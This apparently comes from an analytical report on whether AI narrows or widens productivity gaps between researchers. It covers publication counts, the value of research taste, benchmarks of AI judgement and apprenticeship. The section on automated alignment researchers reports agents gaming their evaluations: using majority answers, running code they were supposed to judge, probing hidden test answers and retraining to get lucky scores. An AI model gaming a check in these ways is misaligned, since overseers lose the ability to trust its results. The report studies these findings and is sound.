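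Without the MIT paper, the view also has no direct measurement of how much taste matters when AI produces the candidates. The trial with Kenyan business owners found a similar pattern, in which stronger performers picked better suggestions from much the same advice. That trial is independent of the MIT paper, so the mechanism remains plausible. But its estimate of the gain for high performers was uncertain, and choosing between ways to run a small business is very different from choosing between hypotheses. None of the remaining evidence supports the claim that AI doubles the output of the best researchers and leaves the output of weaker ones unchanged.

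The paper's unreliability isn't evidence for the levelling view either, because it doesn't show what a sound study would have found.

A sound test of whether AI helps stronger or weaker researchers more would have to randomise access to AI among researchers whose ability is already known. Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, registered a plan for such a trial with more than 400 economics students. They planned to test the students' writing and literature searching first, then see which students gained more from AI. This would be good evidence about execution. A similar trial for research taste would need experienced scientists who choose their own problems, and would probably have to run for years before anyone could judge the results.

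| Study | Outcome | Who is compared | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Wang | Economists' output | People with and without research assistants | Gap narrowed |
| Jiang and Wang | Economists' output | Seniors and juniors | Gap widened |
| Filimonovic and colleagues | Journal articles in the social sciences | Early-career and established researchers | Relative gap narrowed, but possibly through an artefact |
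| Filimonovic and colleagues | Journal articles in the social sciences | Authors in countries far from and close to English in language | Relative gap narrowed |
| Wang and colleagues | Revisions of manuscripts | Less and more established authors | Perhaps levelling; the difference between groups is uncertain |
| Tan and colleagues | Citations over five years | Seniors and juniors | Seniors gained more from citing any AI work, juniors from citing a lot |
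| Tan and colleagues | Citations over five years | Institutions with more and less AI capability | Those in the middle gained most |
| Toner-Rodgers | New materials | Strong and weak scientists | No usable evidence |

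## Is the higher floor one of substance or of polish?

Much of the evidence that AI raises researchers' output comes from counting papers. The floor could rise a lot for the number and presentation of papers, but much less for their substance, meaning what they add to knowledge. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews five measures of research productivity and finds that researchers publish more papers and AI-assisted work attracts a growing share of citations, but novelty and breakthroughs have not kept pace.

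### More papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) studied about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 to arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and compared word frequencies in the two versions. This let them estimate how much of any later abstract AI had written or altered. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 10%, and counted its authors as AI users from then on. They then compared the change in users' monthly output with the change among authors who had no AI-assisted papers.

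| Increase in output after starting to use AI | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, at Asian institutions | 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, at institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | – | 46.2% |

These increases amount to less than one extra paper a year. They were largest for the people most likely to find writing in English difficult, as in Filimonovic and colleagues' study of social scientists.

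The true gains are probably smaller. Renault and colleagues criticized this study, arguing that a first AI-assisted paper tends to appear in a busy period. The comparison group has a similar problem, because someone who stopped publishing in 2023 has no later papers to flag as AI-assisted, so they count as a non-user and lower that group's average.

Co-authorship also inflates the count. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that researchers who had posted on arXiv before 2020 have put their names on sharply more papers in recent years, but that the increase largely disappears if co-authors share the credit for each paper. Kusumegi and colleagues gave every author full credit, but co-authorship can't explain the whole gain, because they still found an increase of about 25% in fields where most papers have one or very few authors.

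### Why good writing became a weaker signal

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether writing style still indicates quality. They measured how complex each preprint's abstract was, based on the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the preprint later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Papers written without AI were more likely to be published if their writing was more complex, but AI-assisted papers were less likely to be. They found the same reversal in 28,000 reviews of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

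Some researchers conclude that complex AI-written language often hides weak science. But reviewers may also dislike prose that sounds like AI, whatever the quality of the research. Because AI tends to make text more complex, the most complex abstracts may come from the authors who put the least work into them.

A signal of quality is useful only if it is harder to achieve in weak work than in strong work. Suppose half of all papers are strong, and that before AI, 80% of strong papers and 30% of weak ones were well written, because careful researchers tend to write carefully.

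| | Strong papers that are well written | Weak papers that are well written | Chance that a well-written paper is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Everyone uses AI | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Only authors of weak papers use AI | 80% | 95% | 46% |

In the second row, a well-written paper is no more likely to be strong than one picked at random. In the third, it is slightly less likely. AI hasn't made any of the research worse in this example, but readers now have to study a paper closely to find out whether it is good.

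Human reviewers seem to have stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, analysed 124,615 human reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. At the start of the period, an abstract whose general vocabulary was one standard deviation more elaborate than average scored 0.14 standard deviations higher. By 2025 this advantage had disappeared. Zheng also examined AI reviews of the same submissions, generated in early 2025 with the same instructions. The AI's scores favoured elaborate vocabulary about equally in papers from every year, which suggests that the human reviewers had changed, and not only the papers.

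AI reviewers may give papers higher scores for polish. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that Baumann and colleagues had AI rewrite 60 papers. The rewrites mostly changed the style and added no experiments, but AI reviewers scored them higher than the originals.

Readers who can't judge a paper by its writing and don't have time to check it may rely on the author's reputation. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models this choice. Each author has a known probability of being right, and readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Suppose a reader gains 1 from a correct result and loses 2 by acting on a wrong one.

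| Cost of checking a paper | Readers ignore authors who are right less than | Readers trust authors who are right at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% of the time | 90% of the time |
| 0.5 | 50% of the time | 75% of the time |
| 0.67 or more | 67% of the time | 67% of the time |

As AI makes papers easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention. Readers have less attention to spare for checking each one, so they check a narrower range of authors. In the last row they check nobody. Nobody then reads an excellent paper by an unknown author or notices that a famous author's paper is bad. Differences in influence between researchers grow even if their work becomes more equal in quality. The reverse happens if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

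Reputation already matters a lot in peer review. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 65% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only its junior author's name, compared with 23% when they saw only the name of its other author, a Nobel laureate. Employers who can no longer judge candidates by their writing may fall back on reputation too.

### Has the substance improved?

There is little sign that the typical paper contains better research. Brand had AI agents check 4,800 mathematical proofs from arXiv papers. Errors were, if anything, more common in 2025 than in earlier years, and they included algebra mistakes that AI could easily have caught before posting. Papers also contained no more theorems than before. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one for every 277 in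 early 2026.

Other evidence is more favourable. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that AI-assisted papers gathered early citations no more slowly than others, although it warns that citations are a poor measure of scientific quality. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored more than a million papers for creativity, which they defined as a combination of novelty and citations. Papers that used AI in the research were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth. Using existing AI tools was mostly associated with new combinations of existing ideas, while adapting AI to a particular problem was associated more with new concepts. But the papers date from 2004 to 2024, so those that used AI mostly used older kinds.

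The same is true of the largest study of AI in science, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026). Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 and trained a language model to recognise those that used AI as a research method, such as a neural network for classifying images. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

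These figures are weak evidence about chatbots, which became widely available only in the last few years of the data. Someone who wrote every paper with ChatGPT but didn't mention AI in their titles or abstracts would probably count as a non-user.

They also don't show that AI caused the difference. Well-funded and ambitious scientists may be more likely to take up new methods. As in Filimonovic and colleagues' study, prolific scientists are also more likely to be classed as AI users, because Hao and colleagues' analysis of careers counted anyone with at least one AI paper. Suppose AI has no effect on output, and 90% of scientists write 2 papers each while 10% write 20. If 0.75% of papers use AI, as in Hao and colleagues' study, a scientist with 2 papers has a 1.5% chance of being classed as an AI user, and a scientist with 20 has a 14% chance. The "AI users" would then average 3.1 times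 as many papers as everyone else. The close match with the real figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that selection alone can create a difference this large.

Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers. But people who start out alike can diverge for many reasons, and the team acknowledges that it can't fully establish cause and effect. The estimate has also changed a lot. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), an earlier version put the increase in papers at only 67%.

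### Production without progress

In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the production of papers began to outpace scientific progress long before chatbots. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress seems to have stayed constant or slowed. For example, in 1970 about 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only about half were.

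Each measure of progress has weaknesses. Nobel committees may take longer to recognise important work than they used to. One citation-based measure doesn't class AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning AI system for predicting protein structures, as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these problems but think the measures together show progress slowing relative to the number of papers and researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that overproduction may itself slow scientific progress. Scientists can read only a limited number of papers, so when more appear, they concentrate on those that are already well known. Unusual work gets overlooked, and the need to publish can give researchers good reason to avoid it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. If they are right, AI could raise the floor on how many papers researchers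 produce while making it harder for anyone's best ideas to get noticed.

A reader of the essay objected that it considers only AI as capable as that of July 2025, while predictions of rapid progress are about far more capable systems. Lemire writes in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming* (2026) that AI can now solve the most difficult mathematical problems and that a professor with a good research plan can have AI carry it out. Such systems could add to knowledge directly, but if people still have to read and understand the results, their attention remains a bottleneck.

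The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that faster execution also changes which ideas people test. Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of producing a result worth 100 days of ordinary work, so testing it is worth 2 days on average. A researcher who needs 10 days for the test should drop the idea. If AI cuts the time to 1 day, the test becomes worthwhile. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) adds that AI can help scientists move into unfamiliar fields by guiding them through the literature, terminology and methods.

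Brand checked 4,800 proofs to see whether error rates had changed. Brand called the idea a "hail mary", and few people would have paid mathematicians to read that many proofs just to find out.

Testing more long shots also produces more false positives. If 100 ideas each have a 2% chance of being right, and a test wrongly supports 5% of the bad ones, researchers will get about two true results and five false ones. Easier testing therefore helps most when researchers can tell the true results from the false ones. They also have to be willing to pursue long shots, but the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported a shift towards safer questions.

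### If everyone asks similar questions

If AI crowds researchers into the same topics, as Elisabeth Bik warned, choosing a different topic may become more valuable. Suppose there are 100 equally skilled researchers and 20 equally important questions. Without AI, five people work on each question and split the credit, so each gets a fifth of a question's value. If AI then steers 90 of them to the same ten questions, and the other ten each take one of the remaining questions, those ten each get a question's full value while everyone else gets a ninth.

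A ninefold gap has opened between people with the same ability, but it disappears if the neglected questions are only a ninth as valuable. A researcher therefore has to find questions that are both neglected and important, which takes taste. Readers also have to notice the answer, and Kuhle's model suggests that they may overlook it unless the author is already well known.

Independent work could also become more valuable for correcting errors. In another part of Kuhle's model, readers rely on an AI summary that reports the majority view of the literature. If independent papers are right 80% of the time, the summary is reliable only while fewer than 37.5% of papers take their answer from the same AI. Above that share, the summary repeats that AI's mistakes.

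The evidence that AI is narrowing research is mixed. Hao and colleagues represented papers as points in a space where papers on similar topics are close together. A sample of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than a sample of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without engaging with each other's results. Hao and colleagues think this is mainly because AI methods draw scientists to topics with plenty of data.

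But they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Papers that share any specialised method are likely to cover more similar topics than papers in general. AI papers were also less than 1% of the total, so they could cover a narrow range of topics without making science as a whole much narrower.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked topic diversity in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 by measuring how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers overlapped. Diversity was flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. An apparent fall in biology and medicine came mostly from standard text such as licence and author-contribution statements.

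This method could miss crowding on a few topics. If 5% of papers moved to a single topic, only one random pair in 400 would consist of two papers on that topic, so the average would barely change. The data also end in 2025, before agents could do most of the execution in computational research.

Evidence from earlier stages of research is mixed. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that US grant proposals with more signs of AI use were more similar to recently funded projects. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who started using AI cited more books and slightly newer, less famous work. AI could be leading researchers to read more widely but propose a narrower range of projects.

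Studies have so far found some clustering among papers that use AI methods and among AI-assisted grant proposals, but they have not shown that chatbots have narrowed science in general. The idea that choosing a distinctive question now matters more is still a conjecture. Testing it would require following researchers with the same AI tools and similar records, and comparing those who took up the AI's suggestions with those who chose their own questions.

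## Will human research taste stay scarce?

If AI widens the differences between researchers by making taste more valuable, those differences can last only while AI itself lacks good taste. Once a beginner can get judgement as good as an expert's from an agent, the expert's judgement is no longer an advantage, however many experiments depend on it.

Suppose a researcher's output is execution multiplied by taste, and the best researcher has ten times as much taste as a typical one. Suppose also that AI gives everyone the same extra execution, and that people can use its taste whenever it is better than their own.

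| What AI provides | Typical researcher's output | Best researcher's output | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 times the execution, no taste | 4 | 40 | 36 | 10 |
| 10 times the execution, taste of 5 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 times the execution, taste of 10 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1 |

The absolute gap is largest shortly before it disappears, so a large gap is no evidence that it will last. The example assumes that a typical researcher can tell when the AI's judgement is better. If only experts can, the gap lasts longer.

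### Why taste may be hard to train

AI companies improve models partly by giving them huge numbers of tasks and rewarding success. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer argues that this is hard to do for research ideas, because nobody can rerun the history of a field to see where a different idea would have led. Iyer cites the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, who thinks taste depends on how much experience people have and how much they learn from each example.

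Examples are scarce because feedback is slow. Someone who starts two major projects a year and finds out two years later whether each one mattered has seen the outcome of about 16 choices after ten years. Published papers don't fill the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that researchers usually publish their successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed.

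Even with enough time, it can be hard to tell whether a project succeeded. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two examples from AI safety, neither of which has known correct answers to train on. Research on the risks of future AI often involves forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, and research on detecting deception depends on working out what a model believes.

AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to check. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years or decades. The prediction covered only tasks that need few new ideas and have easily verified solutions.

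Iyer also describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, in which an agent looking for improvements to an algorithm is like an apple-picking robot that quickly clears the low branches but can't reach the high ones. They estimate that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of skilled human work. Running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth, because the second run could reach only the same low branches. If finding the best ideas takes taste, running more agents won't make up for a lack of it. But better agents can reach higher branches, so the model doesn't imply that people will keep their advantage.

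### How well AI judges research proposals

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. They began with 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from each proposal a question that might have prompted it, such as why a defence that does well on benchmarks fails against new attacks. Baig and colleagues discarded weak questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. Claude then wrote three new proposals for each question.

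Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the 135 proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if a researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one at least two points above the other. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs, which leaves 92 pairs.

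| Who chose between the proposals | Agreement with the researcher's preference |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, low effort | 48% |
| Someone tossing a coin | 50% |

Fable 5 did best of the models tested, which came out between October 2025 and August 2026. Almost all the others did no better than chance, including some that lead on general tests of agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

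The results also suggest that part of Fable 5's shortfall came from a bias toward direct answers. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which put it only about ten percentage points behind the researchers on those pairs. Its overall figure of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than chance. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to prefer the more direct answer, despite instructions not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

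A model taking TASTE must judge a plan before anyone has tried it, whereas the models in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment could see results and change course. The best of those models beat human experts at choosing experiments for ready-made machine-learning problems. Because an AI wrote all the proposals, TASTE measures skill at choosing among AI suggestions, not whether a person or a model could have thought of something better than either option.

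### What expert disagreement implies

Two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

Researchers can have some skill and still agree at a rate this close to chance. Suppose one proposal is better, and each of two researchers independently picks it with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Solving for *p* gives the accuracy that each level of agreement implies.

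| Judgements | Agreement between researchers | Implied accuracy of each researcher |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Pairs in the benchmark | 77% | 87% |

Someone who is right 62% of the time is about as good as the weaker judge in the earlier ten-project example, whose estimates correlated at 0.4 with the truth. If experienced researchers are typically this unreliable, a person with unusually good taste has a large advantage, and AI needs to improve less to match a typical researcher. By the same calculation, Fable 5 picks the better proposal about 64% of the time on the benchmark pairs, where researchers pick it 87% of the time. True accuracy would be lower if researchers share the same mistakes, such as a preference for fashionable methods.

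Agreement with experts also becomes a poor measure once a model is very good. A model that was always right would score only 87%, because the researchers' preferences are sometimes wrong. The ten researchers came from only two organisations, and none had more than four years of experience. A model could match them and still be much worse than the best people in the field.

Transcripts of the discussions give some idea of what people disagree about when they disagree about taste:

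| Reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Someone misread the proposal, or the text or question was unclear | 28% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

AI can already help with the first two by rereading a text and searching the literature. Different expectations are partly testable, because someone can run the experiment and see who was right. Taste in this sense is a forecasting skill, so researchers can measure people's taste and train AI on the results. In the fourth case, two people weigh importance and novelty differently, and both may be right by their own standards. AI can't settle that disagreement, but the disagreement doesn't show that either person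 is a better researcher.

### Can many attempts replace good judgement?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents may have made up for limited taste by trying many ideas. The agents worked on how a strong model can learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes, a small-scale version of people trying to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

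Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and achieved 23% of the possible improvement. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code, and achieved 97%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, so the agents had roughly seven times as long. The agents could also check their score as often as they liked.

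The agents abused this. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent was supposed to predict whether code worked, but it ran the code to find out. Wen and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that agents also discovered some hidden test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the hacks they found but had not predicted any of them.

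The agents' methods also transferred unevenly. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was small enough to be noise. They suspect they adapted it badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

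Anthropic concludes that the number of ideas may compensate for a lack of taste. For example, if one in five of an expert's ideas works and the expert has time to test four, there is a 59% chance that at least one works. If an agent has far worse taste and only one in fifty of its ideas works, but it tests 150, the chance is 95%.

This works only if testing is quick and the test is reliable. If testing an idea takes a team six months, 150 attempts are impractical. If the score has a flaw, 150 attempts give the agent many more chances to find it. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

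People made another small contribution to the agents' success by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still did almost three times as well as the two researchers.

### Starting from human ideas

By August 2026, even a specific idea from an experienced researcher made little difference on a similar problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models to stop showing ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents could test an idea by training a model for about half an hour on a single processor. Scores on several public benchmarks showed whether the idea had worked.

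Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years of experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

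Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck.

They then compared 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to try it faithfully and improve on it, but they could drop it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

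The experiment suggests that an experienced researcher's choice of starting point adds little once agents can read the same papers and test over a hundred ideas. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless to agents, because the agents all began with a survey of published methods. In a separate trial without the survey, they made less progress, though Chen and colleagues ran this comparison only once. The agents also stuck closely to the literature. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from a 2023 paper.

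Agents cheated less often than expected from the April study. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent retrained the same model, hoping for a lucky score. Transfer to production models also looked more promising. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

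### New ideas in mathematics

The agents in both studies mostly recombined known methods. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, AI has also come up with ideas that solved famous problems. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. Its method finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, without making random choices and in time proportional to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three researchers wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the proof.

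*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes another case in which progress came from a change of approach. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that it takes at least five. OpenAI's AI later proved that it takes at least six by showing that any five-colour solution would imply a more orderly one, which can't exist. Gasarch had initially assumed that the AI had searched for a larger network.

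These results are strong evidence that AI can choose a good approach to a problem, but weaker evidence that it can choose the problem, because mathematicians had already identified both problems as worth solving. People still contribute more in some projects. In *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), the human researcher chose the question and had already proved a special case before GPT-6 Astra extended the proof to all networks. For a second result, the researcher suggested building on a colleague's earlier method, and the AI worked out much of the proof and identified the remaining obstacle.

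### When there is no score

Most research decisions can't be checked against a benchmark or by a proof checker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of AI's judgement in everyday research at the company, such as working out why a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions with Claude where a researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

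| Moments | Model | How often the model's step was better |
|---|---|---|
| 129 in which the researcher went wrong | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 51% |
| 129 in which the researcher went wrong | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 64% |
| 127 in which the researcher chose well | Not specified | About 20% |

Anthropic deliberately chose steps where the researchers had made mistakes, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. If the 20% figure also applies to Mythos Preview and every step matters equally, always following its advice would help a researcher only if more than about two thirds of their own steps were mistakes.

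An AI model's suggestions are more useful to a researcher who can tell when to take them. Suppose a weaker researcher goes wrong at 40% of steps and a stronger one at 10%. Mythos Preview would then have a better suggestion at about 38% of the weaker researcher's steps and 24% of the stronger one's. The weaker researcher has more to gain, but needs some of the judgement they lack to recognise the better suggestions.

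People can also make a problem easier for AI by finding a good way to score it. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers by hand. This mattered because agents that optimised for only one benchmark found fixes that didn't generalise. A researcher who can turn a vague worry into several reliable tests can now hand the rest of the project to agents. For now, this is probably one of the main ways good taste helps a researcher pull ahead of others.

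Some of the most important problems may be the hardest to turn into tests. Chen and colleagues warn that future models could have faults that nobody has noticed yet, so no benchmark exists for them. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each test slow. But Anthropic suggests that if agents find better ways to train strong models on imperfect feedback, companies could use those methods to teach AI to judge research that has no clear score.

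### How soon AI might replace the best researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects the change to come soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. In November 2026, they all forecast that such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

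They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. A simple projection of AI's research taste gives a date of July or September 2027, while one that uses staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. In the middle case of the group's main model, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with TASTE but fits Jaffe and Sherburn's results.

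There are reasons for caution about the exact date. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 was only about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed, but the forecasts changed sharply less than three months later. They published the November forecast quickly and warn that it may contain errors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a somewhat later date for a related milestone, telling Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is at least a 60% chance of AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028.

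Even if the forecast is right, human taste could remain valuable for a while, because the definition compares AI working alone with people who have no AI. Suppose AI has 50 times the execution of the best human team but half its taste. The AI alone produces 25 units and the team alone produces 1, so the company would keep the AI. But if the team chose what the AI works on, together they would produce 50. Human taste loses its value only when AI's choices are as good as the team's, or when the team can't make decisions fast enough to keep up.

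### Three paths

Differences between researchers could keep growing if taste remains hard to train. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, but thinks this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. In the future it currently considers most likely, people still set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Each person's decisions would then affect at least a hundred times as much work, so a small difference in taste could have large effects.

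If AI's taste keeps improving, the differences between researchers would instead grow for a time and then collapse, as Ide and Talamàs's model predicts. The collapse may already have begun for problems where solutions can be scored quickly and reliably. On such problems, Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from an expert's idea. The available evidence suggests that people are still better than AI at choosing between untested proposals, but one or two more generations of models could plausibly close the gap.

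After such a collapse, researchers could still differ in how much compute they have. In Anthropic's third scenario, AI builds its own successors, and the pace of progress depends on compute and how efficiently AI uses it. Individual researchers' progress would similarly depend on these two factors. The Google researcher's guess that ten times the compute makes a programme about five times faster implies that a hundred times the compute would make it about 25 times faster. That is more than most estimates of the gap between top and typical researchers before AI.

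Small experiments would remain affordable. At the April study's cost of about $22 an hour per agent, a $5,000 grant would pay for more than 200 hours of an agent's work. But the weak transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 shows why results from small models aren't enough, and few people outside the leading companies can run tests on production systems. Outsiders may also have to use weaker AI. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before its release, so for a time they had a better research assistant than anyone outside could buy.

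## How will beginners become experts if AI does beginners' work?

Most researchers learn their trade by working for someone more experienced. A student cleans data, writes code and searches the literature for a senior scientist, often for less pay than the work is worth. In return, the scientist teaches the student and later writes a reference. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that students learn in this way things that nobody can fully write down, such as a feel for which questions are worth asking and when to trust a result.

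If agents do the routine work, students lose both the practice and the labor they used to exchange for training. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), apprentices can't afford to buy training and can't simply promise to pay for it later. Employers are reluctant to pay for general skills because a rival can hire the person afterwards. Law firms get around this by having trainees earn money for the firm from the start. A firm can bill clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*.

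### When training stops paying for itself

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model how AI affects the bargain in which juniors contribute work in exchange for training. As Fourie (2026) puts it in *AI and the research assistant*, training survives only while juniors contribute enough to make supervising and teaching them worthwhile for seniors.

Suppose an assistant's work saves a senior economist 15 hours a week, supervision takes 5, and a grant pays the wage. Then AI reduces the time the economist would need to do that work alone.

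| | Hours the assistant saves | Hours of supervision | Senior's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| With a chat assistant, the senior could do the work in 6 hours | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| With an agent, the senior could do it in 2 hours | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Same agent, and the assistant adds analyses worth 6 hours | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Same agent, which also answers most of the assistant's questions | 2 | 1 | 1 |

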